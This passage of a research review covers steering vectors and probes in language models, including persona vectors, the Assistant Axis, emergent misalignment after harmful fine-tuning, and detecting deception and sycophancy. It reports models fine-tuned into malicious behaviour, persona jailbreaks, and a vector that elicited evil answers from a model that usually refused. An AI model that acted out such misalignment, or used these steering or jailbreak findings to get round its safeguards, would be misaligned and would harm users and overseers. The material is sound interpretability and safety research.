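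In both studies the prompt stated the trait, so a program that only read the prompt could have detected it too. Chen and colleagues had better evidence from models they fine-tuned on various datasets. Changes in the three traits correlated strongly with shifts in the activations along the persona vectors, even though no prompt asked for the traits. But this is evidence about differences between models, and a monitor also has to identify which individual answers show a trait.

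The evidence on writing is more direct. Chen and colleagues added their three vectors one at a time and got unethical suggestions, flattery and made-up facts, respectively. Subtracting the vectors from models that had acquired the traits in fine-tuning reversed the change but lowered scores on a general knowledge test. They largely avoided this loss by steering during training instead.

Sun and Zhang measured decisions as well as words. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give to another player, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and at high strengths it raised the gift instead of lowering it. With strong steering in either direction, the stated reasoning stopped matching the decision, and the text sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

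A direction can pass demanding tests on a model's activations and still be poor for changing its behaviour. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) extracted vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, which are easy to confuse. The researchers had the model answer the same questions in every role and subtracted its default activations on each question, so that the vectors would capture the role and not the subject matter. They repeated the extraction 30 times per role in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, every extracted vector was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other.

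Steering raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by at most 7.0 points in Llama. A system prompt naming the role did at least as well as steering in Qwen and about 20 points better in Llama. The tests on activations rule out the explanation that Llama's vectors were just noisy, but they used averages over many answers, so they don't establish that the vectors could identify the role from one answer.

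### An audit of 53 traits

These studies cover only a few traits each. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the same method to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They steered at five strengths and used gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

A trait counted as *natural* if its average score was at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added at most 10 points. A trait that started below 70 was *steerable* if it gained at least 10 points and *intractable* if it gained less. Traits were also classed as intractable if the extraction failed.

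| Domain | Number of traits | Qwen3 8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Primary school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The natural traits are mostly ones that developers train assistants to have. They include all nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and ethical, and some clinician traits, such as empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable, and none of those ten was natural in either model.

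Steering most affected styles that the models normally suppress. In Qwen these were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (becoming too closely involved with a patient). In gpt-oss-20b the top five included hyperbole, sycophancy and excessive validation. Sycophancy and hallucination, two of the traits that safety researchers care about most, were steerable in both models.

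A natural trait may still be writable. If a model already scores 90 out of 100 for empathy, steering towards empathy can add at most 10 points. Subtracting the vector and checking whether the score falls would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in general. The audit tested only writing, so it does not show whether the 53 vectors can detect their traits.

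A trait may also be writable when the method cannot extract a vector for it from the original model. The method failed for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce evil answers, so there were none to average. Zeng and colleagues then extracted a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less ethical, and added it to the original. The average evil score rose to as much as 62 out of 100, but with a standard deviation of 44, scores varied widely between answers. When the model still refused, its written reasoning had begun to move towards harmful content before returning to its safety policy.

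Steering two traits at once can fail even when each works alone. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen. In 40 of the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable, both scored over 20 points lower than when steered separately. No other pairs showed this drop. A defence that tries to control several traits together could have the same problem.

### The default assistant persona

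A developer may care more about whether the model is still behaving as the assistant than about any particular trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, from consultants and engineers to ghosts and hive minds. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts. A judge checked how fully the model had taken on the role in each answer. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers where it had, which gave a vector for each character.

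They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the model's default answers lay close to the consultant end. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* more simply, as the average activation for default answers minus the average for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction in every model.

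Lu and colleagues tested when models leave their default persona by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The lowest scores followed messages in which users pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

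This drift along the axis does not by itself show that behaviour changed. In a separate test of behaviour, the researchers gave the model a role and an innocuous question, recorded its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. Answers tended to be more harmful the further the model was from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 (15 to 27% of the variance). Models near that end very rarely gave harmful answers. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures departure from the default persona, which only sometimes leads to harm.

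Much of this information is also in the text. A summary of the user's latest message, computed by a separate small model, explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next answer. A monitor that read only the user's messages might therefore flag many of the same conversations.

The assistant persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions and measured drift with a judge instead of activations. Some models drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in tone, while others drifted little. A single reminder largely restored the intended tone.

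The evidence that the Assistant Axis is writable is stronger. Lu and colleagues gave the models roles such as economist or debugger. The models usually accept these roles but still say they are AI models. Steering them away from the Assistant end of the axis made them more likely to stop identifying as AI. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma.

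Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time. Steering worked mostly by making the models offer harmless suggestions instead of refusing. Activation capping, which limits activations to a normal range along the axis, also reduced harm.

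The same vector can therefore be used both to read the persona and to change it, so the Assistant Axis is a read/write feature in the strict sense, although its readings are rather noisy. The axis also seems to predate assistant training. When the researchers added axes from chat models to the corresponding base models, which had only learned to predict text, the base models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants.

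### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's character much more drastically than a conversation can. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Training on the same code mostly did not have this effect when the request said it was for a security course, so the apparent intent mattered.

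*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same result with bad advice in eight fields. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A likely explanation is that the model already represents malicious characters from its original training on human text. Strengthening such a character makes bad advice about cars more likely, but also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

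To find the features involved, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning, steered with each, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a *toxic persona* latent, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

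On the reading side, the rise in this latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is partly circular, because the researchers had selected latents that rose in nine of the same misaligned models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data gave stronger evidence. The latent's activation rose clearly when only 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at shares between 25 and 75%. A developer could therefore use the latent to detect a problem before ordinary tests found it. Like the persona vectors, though, it measures the model as a whole and does not identify individual bad answers.

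Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent is therefore a read/write feature, but only in the loose sense, like other SAE latents.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They picked 126 latents that had shifted during harmful fine-tuning and had relevant descriptions, such as manipulation or jailbreaks. About 20% of these latents caused misalignment when added to well-behaved models.

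The most effective latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The most effective one in Qwen2.5 7B made only 16% misaligned. Random latents from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment. They are a better control than random directions because they had also shifted strongly in training.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen, subtracting the latent that caused the most misalignment did not reliably correct the misalignment in the fine-tuned models, but subtracting other latents worked much better. In Gemma 2, subtracting a latent associated with megalomaniac declarations brought misalignment close to 1%.

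### One direction across different fine-tunes

A direction computed from a model trained on one harmful dataset can reduce misalignment in a model trained on another, so a developer may not need a new direction for each dataset. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice and computed the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to the original model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. They then took a vector computed in the same way from a model trained on bad medical advice and ablated it in a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. This reduced the second model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

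This is strong evidence that the direction is writable and that different fine-tunes share it. There is less evidence that it is readable. The researchers trained classifiers to tell misaligned answers from aligned ones, but these used the outputs of the components that fine-tuning had added, not the shared direction. The best classifier, for answers on medical topics, was right 69% of the time.

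Those components are interesting because the simplest kind already contains a reading vector and a writing vector. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions called LoRA adapters. A rank-1 adapter takes the dot product of its input x with a vector A, and adds a multiple of another vector B to the activations:

change in activations = (A·x)B

A determines when the adapter acts, and B determines what it writes. Soligo and colleagues trained a single adapter of this kind that made the model broadly misaligned. Its B vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the mean-difference vector at the same layer, although both vectors caused misalignment.

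There seem to be two reasons for this. The vectors share a component, since removing the mean difference from B reduced misalignment by 30%. Their effects also become more alike in later layers, where the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. This is an example of Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that we cannot identify a unique vector from behaviour. In the same model, ablating the mean difference from the activations at that one layer cut misalignment by 76%, so removing a single direction was still enough to block most of the behaviour.

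Researchers can also build a steering vector without contrasting good and bad answers, by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), vectors built this way from a narrow task caused broad misalignment in the original model. Measured misalignment rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the output degenerated. A low misalignment score at high strength can therefore simply reflect incoherent output.

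### The assistant-persona latent

Harmful fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the work on the toxic persona, looked at the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the assistant-persona latent, responds to instructional, explanatory writing on the web. In chats, it responds most strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

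Restoring this latent worked better than restoring any other. Steering along its direction reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in all of the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Every other latent that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. The latent's activation also distinguishes the assistant's turns from the user's and is lower in misaligned models, but OpenAI did not test it as a detector of individual misaligned answers.

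Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour in misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. The toxic persona latent and similar ones, however, could both misalign the original model and restore good behaviour in misaligned ones. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the toxic latents drive misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it.

Raising the assistant score could correct a misaligned model even if lowering it doesn't make a healthy model misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves when its toxic score minus its assistant score is above 0. A healthy model might have a toxic score of 0 and an assistant score of 1, a difference of −1, while a misaligned model might have scores of 2 and 1, a difference of 1. Raising the misaligned model's assistant score to 3 reduces the difference to −1, so it behaves. Lowering the healthy model's assistant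 score to 0 raises the difference only to 0, so it still behaves. A test that steers only one way, on only one model, would therefore show only part of what a direction can do.

### Role-play or the model's own conduct

Most of these directions come from models that researchers had told to play a role. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the original persona-vector method uses a system prompt to bring out the trait. A vector for evil might therefore represent playing a villain on request. It could fail to detect malice in a model that hasn't been told to act evil, and subtracting it might only make the model worse at playing villains.

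The best test so far is in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which used Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf had the model write answers under a neutral prompt, then ran each answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations could come only from the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf computed these differences for four topics and found that they largely shared one small set of directions.

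These directions came only from prompted role-play, but they also controlled the model's behaviour without such prompts. When they were added to the original model, up to 45% of its answers were misaligned, while a random vector of equal size had no effect. Removing them throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But when Nadaf removed the directions only at run time, after the model had become misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%. The rest may depend on other directions.

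So the worry that prompting finds only an act is mostly wrong for broad malice, at least in this model. Removing the directions during training also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent a reckless character. That would fit the view that a misaligned model is in effect playing a character nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, and the phrase "bad boy persona" appears in the written reasoning of some of their misaligned reasoning models.

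In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the overlap. They compared SAE latents in Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote stories. The played characters kept many of the assistant's latents. For example, a latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four characters. Nearly all of the latents for the assistant's traits and identity were absent from characters in stories. If a role is the assistant with something added, that would explain why vectors from role-play carry over to the assistant's own behaviour.

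Role-play adds, among other things, an immersive mode, in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing how it would play one. One latent linked to this mode was active in every story but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant answers. Among the ordinary answers, it was most common when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that distressed users can push a model out of its default persona.

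The overlap helps when writing to the feature but causes problems when reading it. A monitor based on the toxic persona latent could raise an alarm whenever a novelist asks for a convincing villain. Danilov and colleagues' results suggest checking whether the assistant's own latents are active at the same time, which might distinguish a malicious assistant from a malicious character in a story. This check would work less well for role-play, where those latents stay active, or for misaligned models, in which harmful fine-tuning has weakened some of them.

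Even a vector that changes the model's own answers may mainly change their wording. Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in games where another player had previously betrayed the model. Adding the vector raised a judge's ratings of the model's forgiveness in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one of these, the model decides how much money to entrust to the other player. With strong steering, it wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30. The vector came from answers that a judge had rated for forgiveness, so it could easily have captured forgiving language more than forgiving decisions.

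## Evidence on sycophancy, deception and hallucination

Developers especially want to suppress sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Some of the experiments described above successfully steered sycophancy and hallucination, but few tested how well the same directions detect those behaviours. Researchers who tested both in 2026 could often read a feature much better than they could write it. In one experiment, a direction detected invented names perfectly, but steering along it made the model more likely to make up facts about them.

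### Three behaviours in one model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared reading and writing in Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness (recognising that a situation could have serious consequences).

For deception, a system prompt described the model as either honest or deceptive, and the model then read the beginning of a true statement. The sycophancy data came from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), in which a professor states a belief, for instance that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either repeats the error or gives the right answer. The methods were mean differences and two kinds of trained probe, ordinary logistic regression and an attention probe that also learns which tokens to give weight to.

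They measured writing in two ways. In one test, the model read a transcript in which the assistant did not show the behaviour, then answered YES or NO to a question about whether it did. The researchers steered only the activations on the transcript. If D is the probability of YES minus the probability of NO, then

effect on judgement = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_without and D_with are the averages for unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. An effect of 1 means that steering raised D to its usual value for transcripts that show the behaviour. In the other test, the model wrote its own replies under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

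The table shows results on a different kind of data from the training data. The steering strength is 1, which shifts the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

| Behaviour and test data | Direction | AUROC | Effect on judgement | Score of written replies (unsteered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-play | Mean difference | 0.654 | 0.13 | 7.1 (6.7) |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression | 0.706 | −0.02 | 7.9 (6.7) |
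| Deception, role-play | Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.09 | 7.8 (6.7) |
| High stakes, real conversations | Mean difference | 0.737 | 0.72 | 1.9 (1.7) |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.12 | 2.0 (1.7) |
| High stakes, real conversations | Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.25 | 1.7 (1.7) |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Mean difference | 0.802 | −0.92 | 9.4 (1.0) |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.02 | 1.0 (1.0) |
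| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Attention probe | 0.861 | 0.54 | 1.0 (1.0) |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was the best detector and the mean difference moved the model's judgement most, as the covariance explanation predicts. For sycophancy, by contrast, the best detector was a mean difference taken only at the last token of the reply (AUROC 0.879), and the attention probe moved the judgement most.

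The reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies differ only in their last few words, so averaging activations over the whole reply dilutes the difference. The last-token mean difference avoids this problem, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it, so it might have been best for writing too. Among the methods they tested both ways, the attention probe was best both at detecting sycophancy and at moving the judgement, which looks more like agreement between reading and writing than a reversed gap.

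Reading was also weaker than one would expect from the AUROCs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest role-play answers, logistic regression caught only 7.8% of the deceptive ones. Model size may be part of the reason, because a similar probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same data in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The sycophancy probes may partly detect whether the reply repeats the professor's claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed. A detector that checked only for repetition would get an AUROC of about 0.86 on such a mixture. If the arithmetic data have a similar mixture, the best probes were barely better than that. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

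### Judging a transcript or writing one

Bajwa and Poesio's other main finding, which matters more for defences, is that steering often changed how the model judged a transcript without changing what it wrote. At twice the strength in the table, the mean-difference direction for high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement of real conversations, but the average score of its written replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. On prompts like those in the training data, the same direction raised the score of written replies from 4.1 to 7.5, so its effect on writing failed to generalise.

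The disagreement is even sharper for sycophancy. At strength 1, adding the mean difference raised the sycophancy score of the written replies from 1.0 to 9.4 but pushed the model's judgement the wrong way. This is weak evidence that the feature is writable, because the coherence score fell from 8.2 to 4.2. At half the strength the replies stayed honest, and at double the strength they were gibberish.

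Which of the two tests measures writing depends on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a monitor needs information about how the model perceives a text, while an intervention needs to change what the model produces. For a defence against deception, only the written replies count, because a model can become more inclined to call a transcript deceptive without becoming any more or less deceptive itself. In effect, the judgement test uses the model's later layers as a detector and checks whether steering changes that detector's output.

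The judgement test is still informative because it shows that later layers respond to the direction, which a probe's score cannot show. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction behaved similarly in Llama 2 and Qwen2, where it changed the model's answers about whether a request was harmful but was much less effective at producing refusals. However, the unit of measurement can be small. One setting had an effect of −4.30 on the training-style data for high stakes, where the unit is the gap between the unsteered model's answers about high-stakes and low-stakes transcripts. Since D can only range from −1 to 1, that gap must have been less than a quarter of the range.

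Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment measured shifts in the probabilities of prepared answers, which is closer to the judgement test than to free writing. Their experiment on abstaining from factual questions and Li and colleagues' work on TruthfulQA measured answers the model generated itself. Generated text therefore gives some support to the claim that mean differences steer models better than probes do, but less than the number of comparisons suggests.

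In Bajwa and Poesio's results on written replies, each score is an average over only 24 replies, from a judge that nobody checked against human ratings. The experiment also tested only whether steering could induce a behaviour, whereas a defence would usually need to suppress one. For sycophancy, the unsteered replies already had almost the lowest possible score, so there was little to suppress.

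### Output format and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two features in Gemma 2 2B, one that a single vector could both read and write and another for which the usual vector failed.

Output format was the feature that worked. When asked for JSON, a common structured data format, this model always wraps its answer in a code block, which many programs cannot parse. The researchers took the model's output weights for an opening brace, subtracted those for the code-block marker, and scaled the result to length one. This vector separated wrapped from unwrapped output almost perfectly. Adding it to the last six layers at a strength of 3.5 removed the wrapping from all 32 test answers, which remained valid and correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

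This is a read/write feature in the strict sense, but an easy one, because the choice of format depends almost entirely on the first token, and the vector directly makes one first token more likely than the other. Deception is harder to change, since an assistant can't avoid deceiving someone just by starting its answer with a different symbol.

The harder test was hallucination about things that do not exist. The researchers asked the model about invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and about real ones. Linear probes and the mean difference both separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer onward. Yet without steering, the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Adding the mean difference made it refuse fewer of these questions and make up more answers.

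This shows that the mean difference is not always the best direction for changing behaviour. The covariance explanation doesn't imply that it would be, because it doesn't specify how later layers respond to that direction. Galeone and colleagues think their mean difference captured how the prompts were worded more than how the model decides to refuse.

The perfect AUROC may also overstate how well the model represents familiarity with a name. Invented names are made of unusual tokens, and the size of the name's input vector, before the model does any computation, classified 83% of the questions correctly. However, one attention head distinguished well-known real entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model does represent how familiar a name is.

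Galeone and colleagues then built two more directions from the output weights. Their detection direction contrasts cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The", and their refusal direction contrasts "No" and "cannot" with "Yes" and "is". The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the detection direction and −0.06 with the mean difference. They take these low values as a sign that detecting and refusing are separate computations.

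The steering results are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Adding the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities. The same direction detected invented entities almost perfectly, so it is a moderately good read/write feature, even though it is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. By contrast, amplifying one SAE latent 50 times did not change refusals, although that latent was active for 88% of invented entities and no real ones.

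To improve control, they rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

d = cos 15° · d_detect + sin 15° · d_refuse

d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction that is orthogonal to the detection direction. On new questions, steering along d raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as a "Treaty of Valmora". It also made the model wrongly refuse one of 55 questions about real things.

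The improvement may not be due to the rotation itself. On the new questions, Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction only with no steering, not with the unrotated direction. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

Sadeghi and Becker did get models to abstain more often by steering along the mean difference between questions the model could answer and questions it could not. Their labels describe the model's own performance, whereas Galeone and colleagues' describe whether something exists. Steering along a mean difference may work better when its labels are closer to the behaviour the researcher wants to change.

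### Sycophancy and honest agreement

Steering along a direction can also change behaviours that should stay the same, in addition to the intended one. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests whether steering Llama 3 8B against sycophancy also makes it disagree with true statements.

The test presents both sides of a topic in separate conversations. In one, the user thinks that cats are better than dogs, and in the other, that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is probably just agreeing with the user, while a model that agrees with only one may have a stable preference. For example, Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed with the reverse, so its agreement may reflect a preference rather than sycophancy.

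Buchan computed the mean difference between the model's activations before disagreeing and before agreeing answers, at layer 8 of 32, and added it to the activations during generation. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but by only 14% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement over 90% of the time, so different starting points do not explain the difference.

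The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement. Buchan found the main directions of variation for each and measured how much the two sets overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. But the steering direction lay about equally within both sets. He concludes that the distinction was readable from the residual stream but not writable there, at least with this method.

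The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the steering direction came from all agreement versus all disagreement, so there was no reason to expect it to target only sycophantic agreement. Buchan did not try the obvious alternative, the mean difference between sycophantic and factual agreement. The evidence that sycophantic agreement can be read from the activations is also uncertain. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste and the factual ones mostly science, so the activations might differ because of the subject matter, and splitting them at random does not control for that.

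The effect of an edit may also depend on where in the model it is made. Buchan suggests that individual attention heads might separate sycophantic from genuine agreement even though the residual stream mixes them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* argues that forms of sycophantic behaviour are causally separable. Bajwa and Poesio cite it as finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement become distinct only around the middle of the network, well after layer 8.

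For a developer, the side effect in ordinary conversations may be the bigger problem. The sycophancy depended on a prompt that told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with the same statements only 5% of the time, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Steering at half the original strength still reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, whereas with the casual prompt the same strength reduced it by only 3%. A defence that steered in every conversation would therefore do more damage in conversations where the model was already rarely sycophantic.

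### Reading one thing and writing another

In four further studies, researchers could read features well but not write them well. In three of these, they read one feature and tried to change a different behaviour, which makes the failure less surprising.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model did not always use information about its situation when choosing its moves. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still moved into it.

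A small nonlinear network predicted how decided the model was among the four possible moves from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. At the same tokens, the researchers then added a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal size. But how decided a model is and which move it prefers are different features, so being able to read the first gives little reason to expect control over the second.

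Changing the text of the model's reasoning influenced its choice of move much more than intervening on the directions Okcu and colleagues tried. When they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident it had been.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a loss they have already settled. In Gemma 3 4B, the mean difference between settled and paper outcomes correctly ranked the two prompts in 91% of held-out pairs and 93% of a small set of newly written pairs. The figure was 81% on the prompts that asked for a bet.

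Steering either way along this direction did not change the median bet or the median risk rating at any strength. It also had only a small effect when the model was asked directly whether an outcome was settled. Strong steering one way raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and strong steering the other way lowered it to 12%.

There was little reason to expect steering to change the bets. In Walsh and Barkett's tests of 25 models without steering, the responses did not follow the human pattern. Within matched pairs in Gemma, a larger difference along the direction hardly predicted a larger difference in the bet. The model seems to represent whether a loss is settled without using that information to set the size of its bet.

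In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how much an answer emphasises each of four values, including factual accuracy and social justice. Their probes detected which of these values a climate question involved. Their steering vectors were mean differences between activations with and without a prompt to emphasise a value. In Llama 3.1 8B, each probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the steering vector for the same value. This comparison, too, is between a feature of the question and a feature of the answer.

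Pan and colleagues' results in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B suggest that the probe directions are not causally inert, although they describe them that way. They measured how often a judge thought that steering had increased the emphasis on the target value, minus the average for the other three values. Steering scored 5.8 percentage points with the probe directions and 5.9 with the mean differences.

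The mean differences were unspecific because they overlapped. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding 1 unit of the first also raises the score along the second by 0.8. Adding 2.78 units of the first and subtracting 2.22 of the second raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Applying this correction to all four directions raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly by reducing the effect on the other values. A plain instruction to emphasise the target value scored 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected directions' 14.0.

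In the remaining study, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried to write the same property that they read. They trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve puzzles in which it combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from a dead end. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They did better than chance from early in the solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

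No direction consistently improved the answers. The experiments tested probe weights, mean differences and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely, and varied the layer, component, token position and strength. In the main tests on attention heads, steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers. The mean difference that corrected 5 made 4 others wrong, and the trained vector that corrected 5 made 3 others wrong.

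This is the most thorough search of the four, although the model is far smaller than any assistant. A successful vector may also be impossible here, because each puzzle needs different steps and a fixed vector cannot contain the solution to all of them. A model can represent that its current steps are wrong without representing the correct ones. Deception and sycophancy may be easier to write in this respect, because a model that lies or flatters often already represents the honest answer.

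### What a failed write rules out

A failed attempt to write a feature rules out only the directions, layers and strengths that the researchers tried. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. If the later layers respond to only one direction, a small push along an unrelated direction has under 2% of the effect of a push of the same size along the right one. Testing a few directions therefore leaves almost all of the space unexplored.

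Small changes in the setup can make steering that works appear to fail. In Galeone and colleagues' format experiment, steering had no effect at strengths below 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5. A test that stopped at 2 would have suggested that the feature was not writable. Buchan's direction had large effects at layer 8 and almost none at layer 24. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the best layers for steering on high stakes and sycophancy were at least nine layers earlier than the best layer for detection, so steering where the probe works best could easily miss the effect. Walsh and Barkett tried only one layer and steered only at the final token.

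A failed edit is more informative if a different edit at the same place succeeds. Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's entire state at the 12 tokens with the state from another decision. At the best layer, this made the model choose the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. So those tokens contain information that influences the move somewhat, and the chosen directions didn't capture it. But because even this replacement failed in most cases, much of what determines the move is probably elsewhere, such as in the activations for earlier parts of the reasoning. A better direction at the same tokens might therefore help only a little.

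## Whether one can tell in advance that a direction is writable

Testing a direction on a model's written answers takes many generated texts, a judge, and a search over layers and steering strengths. Researchers have therefore proposed indicators that take less work to predict whether steering will succeed. A useful indicator has to vary between candidate directions in a way that matches the later effects of steering. Several indicators help to rank candidates, but each has failed in some cases, so none can yet replace a test of behaviour.

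### Detection accuracy

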